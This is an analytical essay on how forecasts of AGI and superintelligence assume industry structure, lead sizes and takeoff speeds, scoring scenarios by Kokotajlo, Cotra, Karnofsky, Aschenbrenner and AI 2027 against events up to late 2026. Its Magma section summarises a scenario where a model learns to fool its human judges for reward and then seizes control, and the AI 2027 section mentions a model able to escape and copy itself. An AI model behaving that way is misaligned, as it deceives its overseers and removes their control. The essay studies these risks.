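# Industry structure in forecasts of AGI and superintelligence: how many developers, how large a lead, and what follows for risk

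## What a forecast of superintelligence has to assume about the AI industry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually every mental task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to build these systems, and for some years researchers have been writing detailed forecasts of when they might arrive, whose model might get there first, and what might happen to everyone else. The predicted outcomes range from general prosperity to human extinction. Much of the difference depends on the structure of the industry, such as how many firms are at the front and how many months separate them.

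A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models among the most capable of their time. Its main input is compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. After release, the developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it.

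Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a weak system this is a defect to fix, but if the system can outthink its overseers, people could permanently lose control.

### Why write a story

A scenario forecast is a story with dates and quantities, which readers can argue with now and check later. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, about one company a few months ahead of its rivals. They wrote it period by period, each following from the one before, then threw the draft away and did it again. Because scenarios have dates, forecasters can follow the practice described in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, which is to write one, wait a few months, see what came true, and change their method accordingly.

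Forecasters also use probability estimates and economic models. A probability estimate gives the chance of an event, such as a 50% chance of AGI by some year, without describing how the event would come about. An economic model uses equations to calculate an output from inputs, so anyone can change an input and see how the result changes. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, for example, models investment and automation to estimate the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earn doing it. A forecaster can use either tool without specifying what a rival company does the month after the leader's breakthrough.

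Writing a forecast as a story requires deciding what the leader does with its lead. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, borrows an example from the writer Gwern. Suppose the United States sets out to beat China to AGI and succeeds with a year to spare. It could use that year to hack the Chinese programs, license the technology to them, or simply enjoy the growth until the rival systems arrive. The goal of winning the race doesn't settle which of these it should do.

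The same essay also describes the drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario follows one path, and a writer can't gracefully say that the government nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell the firm guesses from the loose ones. People, including the writer, also rate events as likelier when they can picture them easily. And if a story has ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. One remedy is to write several scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five, ranging from a new AI winter to an explosion in capability, which are meant to be used together to test policies.

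### Five assumptions

A scenario's ending usually depends on five assumptions about the AI industry and the states around it, while most other details could change without affecting the ending.

1. How many frontier developers are there? With one, nobody else has to agree to a pause. With thirty, any of them can spoil it.
2. How large is the lead? A lead here is the time, usually in months, that a rival needs to reach what the leader can already do.
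3. Does the lead grow or shrink? A leader whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away, while a rival who copies ideas, learns from the leader's models or steals them may close in.
4. Who holds the compute? Automated researchers run on chips, so a developer's compute share, the fraction of the world's AI computing power it can use, limits how many of them it can put to work.
5. What do governments do? They may stay out, fund a favorite, cut off a rival's chips, make competitors merge or take a project over.

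A writer who doesn't specify how many AI developers there will be, or how large a lead one will have, still assumes an answer. For instance, a story about what "the AI" does next assumes a single developer, even if the writer didn't intend that. A scenario is unipolar if one company, state or AI system is far ahead of all others, and multipolar if several stay close enough that none can dictate to the rest.

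### Takeoff speed

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the subject widely known, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Forecasters now tend to say fast for months and slow for years, so nearly all of today's dispute is about takeoffs Bostrom would have called moderate. The AI Futures Project, for example, estimates that getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually everything would take a year and a half at full speed.

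It also matters whether "takeoff" refers to AI capability or to its impact. Davidson separates the two because regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay the economic effects of very capable systems for years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on impact, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario that worries some forecasters, in which capability advances quickly inside the laboratories but spreads slowly outside them, so that outsiders have little idea what systems the leading developer has.

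AI could accelerate research by automating most of the work. If AI does nine tenths of it almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole takes a tenth of the time, a tenfold speed-up. Automating half of the remaining work doubles the speed-up to twenty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that because each further step toward full automation adds more speed than the last, a company competing with others loses more and more by holding back. Anything AI cannot hurry, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited stock of chips, limits the speed-up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) identifies compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organizations as the likely constraints, but still considers some speed-up plausible.

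There is evidence of the early part of this curve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and says of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet". Code shipped is a poor measure of research progress, though, so research may not have sped up nearly as much.

### The same three months, with and without a speed-up

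In this example, which uses invented numbers, company A is three months ahead of company B. The unit of progress is a month of ordinary research, meaning what either company would get done in a month with human researchers alone. A reaches level zero on January 1, when it builds an AI good enough to do research. B, working at the ordinary pace, will reach it on April 1.

If the AI turns out not to speed up research, A is at 3 months of research progress on April 1 and B is at 0, so A has the better product for a few months. If the AI makes research ten times faster and A keeps it in-house, A is at 30 months on the same date, two and a half years of ordinary research ahead. B now has such an AI too and also works ten times faster, so it reaches 30 on July 1, when A is at 60. A's lead is still three months on the calendar, but the gap in what the two companies can do is ten times as wide as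 it would be without the speedup.

If A sells access from the first day, B also runs ten times faster from January 1. B starts three months behind, so by April 1 it is 27 months of progress past where A stood on January 1.

| | A on April 1 | B on April 1 | Gap, in months of ordinary research | Time B needs to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| Tenfold, A keeps the AI to itself | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3 months |
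| Tenfold, A sells access at once | 30 | 27 | 3 | about 9 days |

A phrase like "three months ahead" means little unless the reader also knows the speed of research and the leader's sales policy. Real companies fall somewhere between the last two rows. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's remark about product plans, but it does describe the middle row.

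The toy model leaves out differences in chips and limits on how much research remains. If B has fewer chips and manages only a fivefold speed-up, the gap keeps widening after April. If only 60 months of ordinary research remain before hard limits, A reaches the limit on July 1, B reaches it on October 1, and A's advantage is gone. *AI 2027* makes the same point about limits using a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 100, a developer would run through five to ten years of remaining discoveries in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stall.

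Copying can also limit how far a leader gets ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that slows down on purpose, but its equations also apply to one that doesn't. Each month the follower advances at its own pace a, plus a fraction δ of the gap G, because there is more to learn from a leader who is further ahead. Suppose A does ten months of research per month and B does one, and B also makes up half of the gap each month by copying. Once the gap reaches 18 months, B gains nine months of progress per month by copying and one from its own work, which matches A's pace, so the gap stops growing. If A then halted, B would catch up in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months, here about 4.6, compared with 18 without copying. A scenario in which the leader pulls away for good in effect assumes that δ is near zero, because of secrecy, security or the leader's speed.

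### One winner or many

The idea of a single winner is older than the present AI industry. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The main benefit Bostrom saw was an end to arms races. The danger was that a bad singleton would have no neighbors to overtake it, invade it or shame it into reform. A singleton could arise if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up.

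*Superintelligence* turned that remark into an argument, which Grace (2014) summarizes in *Superintelligence 7*. A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends on the gap between the first project and the next, which in past technological races has been a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore be over before the runner-up's began. A rival that began its takeoff shortly after the leader could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress accelerates during a takeoff. Bostrom added that states that saw this coming might want to monitor the projects or take them over, and that a large project is easier to find than a small secret one.

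The economist Robin Hanson had been disputing this picture with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky since 2008, and they later collected the exchange in a book. Hanson's answer to Bostrom appeared in 2014 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that a project starting with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over the world only by out-innovating everyone else combined. Better software helps to make better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, the project gains little on them. If the project keeps its inventions to itself, it forgoes the revenue that would pay for more. Hanson also doubted that there was one thing to invent, and compared the lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines forging one and waving it about in the town square. In Hanson's view, intelligence was a name for being good at many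 tasks by means of thousands of separate parts.

Parts of this argument have not held up well. Hanson expected software to rival human abilities "in centuries", and large language models learned a wide range of skills from one training recipe, which fits poorly with his picture of thousands of separately built parts. The frontier developers of 2026 are also not tiny. The commercial half of the argument has held up better, since AI companies sell access to their models, as Hanson said innovators would.

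In a guest passage in Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same calculation, a developer with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold gain. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, also argued that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to make than the invention itself, so somebody will build nearly-AGI first, and the world will already be changing by the time AGI arrives.

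A slow takeoff does not guarantee an industry of many competing firms either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could gain such an advantage even if progress were gradual. Within a few months Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*, realized that one of the key arguments had an important flaw. A later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, restated the original argument in a better form, explained the flaw and revised Kokotajlo's overall view to account for it.

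Both positions still appear in current writing, but with automated research in place of Bostrom's lone machine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does the research, any gap widens faster and faster, making even a small lead insurmountable. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the companies expect that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, that followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them, and that an AI able to overwhelm today's systems might not overwhelm one only slightly behind it.

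Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about what AI will improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish between AI that improves only AI software and AI that also speeds up chip design and manufacturing. They expect a software-only explosion to concentrate power in one country or company by default. An explosion that needs the whole supply chain would spread power across many countries and industries, because no single developer owns the factories.

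## Scenarios written from 2021 to 2024, and how their assumptions have fared

Some of the older scenarios describe years that have now arrived, so they can be checked against events. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote linked essays about a fictional company called Magma. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays that the US government would end up in charge of the race to superintelligence.

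The scenarios had different aims, which affects how to score them. Kokotajlo gave his best guess at what would happen. Cotra and Karnofsky deliberately simplified theirs to think clearly about one company's choices. Aschenbrenner was both predicting and campaigning.

### Four companies and no leader

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) begins in 2022, with OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all running enormous models trained on images and video as well as text. Kokotajlo wrote little else about who is at the front. He put no company ahead of the others and gave no figure for how far behind any of them is. Google's parent company already owned DeepMind, so the four developers amount to three separate companies. Anthropic, then a few months old, doesn't appear.

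He was more specific about the cost of staying at the front. By 2023 in the story, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a significant part of Nvidia's chip output. In 2024 nobody trains anything much bigger. Computing gets about ten times cheaper, and better methods cut the computing needed by another factor of ten, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million in 2025. The lower cost mostly doesn't bring in more companies, because small firms find it easier to use Google's models than to build their own.

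By 2026 the internet in the story has split into four territories, for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and each has chatbots that share its politics. The chatbots outside the Western left's territory are "generally less advanced", so China's trail, though Kokotajlo didn't say by how much. Open-weight models play no part. The United States and China start fighting over chips in 2024, using export controls and tariffs. Various countries pass patchy rules against AI propaganda, but gridlock keeps Western governments from doing much else.

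The story stops there because he found the next chapter hard to write. He explained in a later note that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. The companies in the published chapters hardly interact, so a reader couldn't have told whether the number of companies contributed to that ending.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". That seems fair for the technology. He foresaw chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they work, then groups of AI agents that check one another, and he got the years about right. He did worse on the industry. The fight over chips began in 2022, two years earlier than he predicted, and the chip shortage did not ease in 2024. Left and right did not end up on separate AI systems,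 partly because technology companies became less openly partisan than he had expected, and some switched sides. He thought he had also overestimated how fast new chip factories would appear, but that his predictions there were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge".

He has since given a rough number of leading companies. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, he imagined "one to five companies", each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Having five companies instead of one would do little to ease that worry.

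### Magma

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (July 2022) describes one company, Magma, and one model, Alex. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human judges like the result. The judges make mistakes, and Alex learns that it sometimes gets more reward by fooling them. While people can still correct it, it mostly behaves. Later Magma runs huge numbers of copies to do research, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to get whatever it is after. Cotra thought a takeover more likely than not under three assumptions: this kind of training keeps working as models grow, the company takes only basic precautions, and companies race ahead without pausing before their models are able to defeat humanity.

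Magma is the only company in Cotra's scenario, but the racing assumption makes it move at the pace of an industry with several. Cotra expected that if very powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build it, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She wrote that this simplified scenario was "not my mainline picture" and that she expected slower progress, more specialized models, and years of training through real use.

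Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a fictional company, Magma, that thinks it could build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to set off an explosion in science and technology) within a year. Magma has more than six months but less than two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. If Magma goes ahead, it may release a misaligned system, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it holds off, a less careful developer may release a misaligned system instead, which he calls inaction risk. Magma can use its lead to make its own system safer by training weaker AIs as checks on the strong ones, looking inside its models for signs of deception, and looking for the security holes a misaligned AI would use.

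Karnofsky wrote about a single lab, Magma, "purely for convenience", and added that he would say largely the same things about the others. That seems reasonable for advice but less so for a forecast. Five companies could all follow the same checklist, but that is less likely than one company following it, and if the other four are only weeks behind, Magma doesn't get its six-month lead.

His follow-up, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, deals more with the rest of the industry. Magma can reduce some of the competitive pressure by making deals with competitors, from sharing information to giving them equity or merging. Karnofsky also imagined an international agency, IAIA, which tracks dangerous projects and tries to shut them down. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body, and its influence comes mainly from its reputation. In the worst case, it recommends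 that governments suppress AI development elsewhere, by military threat or cyberattack if necessary. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency mean well and trust each other, and he acknowledged that this was optimistic. He mostly wrote about incautious or dangerous actors rather than naming China. The closest the analysis comes to considering open-weight models is the risk that one of those actors obtains Magma's trained parameters.

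A reply, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, gives two estimates of the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI, one from each author. The estimates are 25% and 56%, with ranges that together run from 10% to 78%. Both are for the same company with the same lead, so the disagreement must have come from something else, such as how hard alignment is. The reply suggests that others look at how likely Karnofsky's assumptions are, and at how Magma's strategy would change if some of them changed.

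### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner (2024) is the only one of these writers who counted the leaders in advance. In a footnote to *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he expected "2-3 or so leading players" as AGI approached. He thought few companies could keep up because computing clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies had begun to keep their best methods secret. He expected the same forces to widen the gaps. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes his forecast of "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. He still thought open models, a couple of years behind the frontier, could help spread the benefits of AI.

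Aschenbrenner gave China a large role in *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he judged that Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American labs. One of the better ones, Yi-Large, had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4's release. But he thought China could get back into the race by building more power plants and data centers than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He reckoned that within a few years the West's better algorithms might give the same advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He also thought security at the labs was so poor that China could erase a lead built over years with a single theft, by taking either the algorithms or a finished model.

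He never said how long the American lead was, but he compared a lead of two years with one of two months. With two months there would be no margin for safety, because each side would fear that any delay would hand superintelligence to the other. With two years the leader could stop for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe. That pause would use up a quarter of the two-year lead, but it is three times as long as the two-month lead.

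Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. The American-led coalition had weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against tens of thousands of Iraqis. He argued that if superintelligence packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and in a fast enough takeoff a lead of months might be enough. He concluded that treaties would not hold, since a country that cheated for a few months could gain a decisive advantage. This is in some tension with his plan for safety, which requires the leader to give up part of the lead it needs to dominate its rival. If months are decisive, a six-month pause would give up a lot of military advantage, even for a leader that starts two years ahead.

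Aschenbrenner argued that the government should take charge, and in Situational Awareness he predicted that a national project would be under way "by late 26/27/28". The two or three leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily into one project, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join. He thought only a state could keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also thought rival companies would find it hard to use any of their lead for safety, since each would fear the others, while a single merged project could decide to slow down.

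Aschenbrenner wasn't confident that such a project would be competent, but he insisted that it was coming and called this claim "not normative, but descriptive".

### The front of the industry in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and Google is next. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and other posts from November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index, with 65 points, and an OpenAI model second. Meta (formerly Facebook), one of Kokotajlo's four, scored 44 with its new Muse Wonder, although the test did not include the stronger "Full" version.

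First place changes hands often. On the LMArena leaderboard, where users vote between two anonymous answers, Google took the top spot in March 2025, OpenAI in August and Google again in November. In early 2026 competition shifted to coding agents, which matter more for this subject because AI companies use them to speed up their own research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, from the middle of the year, describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the almost undisputed leader for a time. Within a couple of months OpenAI had caught up, and many insiders were going back to its tools. Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2026) found in May that Google still had no serious competitor to Claude Code or to OpenAI's Codex. At that point, then, three companies were at the front in chatbots but only two in coding agents. By the autumn OpenAI held the record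 on a broad index of capabilities, and in November Anthropic took it.

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a gap in scores can be converted into a rough gap in time. The research group Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had scored 174. The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September data insight from Epoch. At that rate, the five-point gap is equivalent to a little over four months.

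Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was a matter of days, at least in public. On November 17, eight days after Anthropic released its new model, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A model of that size takes more than eight days to train, so OpenAI must have had it well under way before Anthropic's release. The four-month figure measured how far Anthropic's new model was ahead of OpenAI's old one.

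The index is also too coarse to measure short leads. At 14 points a year, one point represents about 26 days of progress, so two models with the same rounded score could be most of a month apart. A month's lead would matter little in an ordinary year, but during a takeoff with a tenfold speed-up it would equal ten months of ordinary research.

### What release dates hide

Public scores can't settle who is ahead, because companies don't release models on the day they finish them. Suppose company A finishes a model on January 1 and uses it in-house until releasing it on May 1, while company B finishes an equally good one on March 1 and releases it on April 1. B would appear to lead by a month from the release dates, although A was two months ahead. If the models speed up research, A would also have had two months of faster work that B did not.

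Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. The company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Second Thoughts compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, the best models ordinary customers could use, when it described OpenAI as having caught up with Anthropic. Mythos was already breaking records on software tests, so Anthropic's real position was probably better than that comparison suggests. OpenAI has had a similar advantage, according to the manager who said Astra let his team bring plans forward while outsiders couldn't get it.

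Estimates of the lead can err in either direction. OpenAI may also have had something unreleased in the spring of 2026, and a company with a clearly leading public model may have nothing better in-house. Outsiders mostly learn about internal models when a company chooses to talk about them, which is more likely when the company is doing well. The real gap between the top two is therefore hard to estimate. The near-tie in November is evidence against a lead of many months, but it doesn't rule out a lead of two or three.

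### Scoring the assumptions

The scores below are for December 2026.

| Scenario | Assumption | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Several Western companies have comparable models | Held | Anthropic and OpenAI are close and Google is near, though Meta has fallen back and Anthropic was not in the story |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The US and China fight over chips | Held | It started in 2022, two years earlier than in the story |
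| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Left and right use separate AI systems | Failed | Kokotajlo counts this as a miss |
| Cotra, 2022 | Companies keep training stronger models without a pause | Held so far | The test comes when models could defeat humanity |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The leader has 6 to 24 months before anyone else deploys transformative AI | Not yet testable | Nobody has deployed such a system, but public near-ties count against it |
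| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Two or three leading developers | Held | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google third |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Gaps between leading labs widen | Failed in public | The top two tied in November; gaps between internal models are unknown |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Open models fall a couple of years behind | Failed | Estimates of the lag run from a few months to about a year |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | China steals American algorithms or models | Not yet testable | Successful theft would probably stay secret |
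| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The US starts a government project by 2028 | Not yet testable | Two years remain |

Aschenbrenner expected high costs and secrecy to keep the number of leading developers small and the distance between them large. They did keep the number small, but the leaders have stayed close together, at least as far as is publicly known. One explanation is that secrets leak. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. Another possibility is that a few rich companies, hiring from the same pool of people and buying similar chips, arrive at similar results at about the same time. On either account, a scenario with very few developers needs a further reason for one to be far ahead, such as an AI that speeds up its owner's research and that nobody else can use.

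Assessments differ on how far open models trail the closed frontier. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (June 2026) marks Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models would fade as wrong, and puts two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind. Its author says AI probably wrote more than 30% of the scorecard, so it is best treated as one reader's rough grading. Interconnects reports that five or six months after Claude's jump in coding ability in December 2025, no open model had matched it, and that catching up might take a year or more. Even that lag would be well short of the couple of years Aschenbrenner expected.

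If the shorter figure is right, the American lead over China on published tests is much closer to his two months than to his two years, so by his reasoning the United States has little margin for safety. The actual margin may be larger, because American companies have unreleased models and more computing power.

Aschenbrenner had also expected a national mobilization to bring China close. A commenter on *How did Leo do?*, a 2026 evaluation of his forecasts, pointed out that the Chinese government has been hindering its own AI companies by discouraging or delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. It seems to care more about building up Huawei, its national champion in chips, than about racing to AGI. A reply mostly agreed, but questioned whether anyone should expect to have enough evidence about espionage by now. So the gap is small even without the mobilization he expected, and whether theft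 helped is unknown.

### Claims too vague to score

Kokotajlo's "generally less advanced" is right about the direction of China's gap, but it would have been right whether the gap was two months or five years. Aschenbrenner's "far more divergence" is similarly vague, with no unit or date. The table marks it as failed because the public gap between the leaders is about as small as a gap can be, but a defender could say that Aschenbrenner meant the years after 2026. Of the three writers, only Karnofsky gave a figure for the lead that readers could compare with an index, and his scenario has not begun yet.

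Quantitative forecasts have mostly covered questions other than industry structure. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run-rate revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two had reached $100 billion by July. This fits a frontier with very few companies, since at least two are bringing in money for the next generation of models faster than expected. The combined figure doesn't show which of the two is ahead, and it leaves out Google.

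Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project is the hardest to judge. He made it firmly but allowed for almost any form, including outright nationalization, a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state, or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. National-security agencies are already more involved with AI companies than they were in 2024, and a few large defense contracts could be called "The Project". The details he gave make a better test. In his scenario, the leading labs merge, the core researchers move to a secure location, and Congress appropriates trillions. If at the end of 2028 the companies are still separate and their researchers still work at their own offices, the prediction has failed, however many contracts they have signed.

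## AI 2027: one company a few months ahead

Aschenbrenner wrote about the American lead but never said how long it was. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives the length of the lead at nearly every stage of its story and estimates how fast research is going at each point, so a reader can change one number and see which events still make sense.

The leading company is OpenBrain, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. The other American companies are unnamed. The scenario was the team's best guess, but they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

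### Who is how far behind

In late 2025 OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. By early 2026 several of them have public models that match or beat OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, including one that is open-weight. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a better model that its own researchers have already been using. Late in the year, when competitors again seem to be catching up, it releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much.

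DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, mainly because it is short of chips, and the Chinese government begins gathering the country's AI companies around it. The team had considered whether the gap was smaller, because in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1, only a month after o1 came out. But OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so the team thought OpenAI must have had something as good as R1 a few months before o1's release.

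In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and decides not to release it. In February China steals the model's weights, its trained parameters. DeepCent needs some time to get the stolen model running well, but it now has the same model as OpenBrain. It then falls behind again, and by August it trails by two months.

In July 2027, the trailing American companies release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. They lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. DeepCent is only about two months behind because it has a model stolen from OpenBrain. Without the theft, it would probably be at least as far behind as the American companies, and OpenBrain would have no rival within two months of it.

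| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | OpenBrain's progress multiplier | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | US companies 3 to 9 months behind |
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 to 2 | DeepCent about 6 months behind |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | US companies about 6 months behind in July |
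| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | DeepCent 2 months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | DeepCent still 2 months behind |

### How the lead compounds

OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at AI research, keeps it off the market, and uses copies of it to develop the next model. Each new model raises the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI help speeds up work on algorithms, so the next one arrives sooner.

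In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold. This raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments still need chips. AI 2027 assumes that a multiplier above about 25 requires AI with much better judgment about which experiments to run than the best human researchers. Readers who doubt that AI will get that good so quickly have reason to disregard the table's rows after August.

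If OpenBrain sold Agent-2 to everyone, its rivals would speed up too. The team gave several reasons why the company wouldn't do this. Safety testers find that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, which gives OpenBrain a respectable reason to hold it back. The company also wants to concentrate on its own research, and the model is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no natural point at which to stop training and sell it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, adds that companies in the middle of a takeoff would rather spend their resources on going faster than on releasing models.

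OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals hardly changes. It is three to nine months at the start and about six months in July 2027. But research speeds up, so a six-month lead represents more progress. In late 2025, it was worth about six months of ordinary algorithmic progress. From January to July 2027, OpenBrain does two months of work at a multiplier of 3, three months at 4 and one month at 10. That makes 6 + 12 + 10 = 28 months of ordinary progress, and probably more, because the multiplier also rises between the reported dates.

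### What two months means in August 2027

DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, so DeepCent is roughly two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months. If it rose steadily, it averaged 17.5, and the gap is 2 × 17.5 = 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The gap would be 20 months if the multiplier had stayed at 10 until the last day, and 50 months if it had jumped to 25 on the first day.

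In mid-2026, DeepCent was six months behind OpenBrain, which amounted to between six and nine months of ordinary progress. Its lag has since shrunk to two months, but the amount of ordinary progress it needs to catch up has at least doubled, and has perhaps grown eightfold.

At its August speed, DeepCent would need two to five months to cover that distance. It would get faster as its AIs improved, but it has less computing power than OpenBrain and is moving at only about half the pace, so it would probably take longer than the two months OpenBrain took. AI 2027 is consistent with this, putting DeepCent three months behind by November. If OpenBrain's multiplier averaged 50 over those three months, the gap would be 150 months of ordinary progress, or more than twelve years, provided that much progress was still possible.

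The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the team estimated account for about half of recent AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress about five times, and one of 25 about thirteen times. On that broader measure, the two-month gap in August equals roughly one to two years of progress at the usual rate, which is still large but much less than the multipliers suggest.

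### Why a two-month lead is a reason to continue

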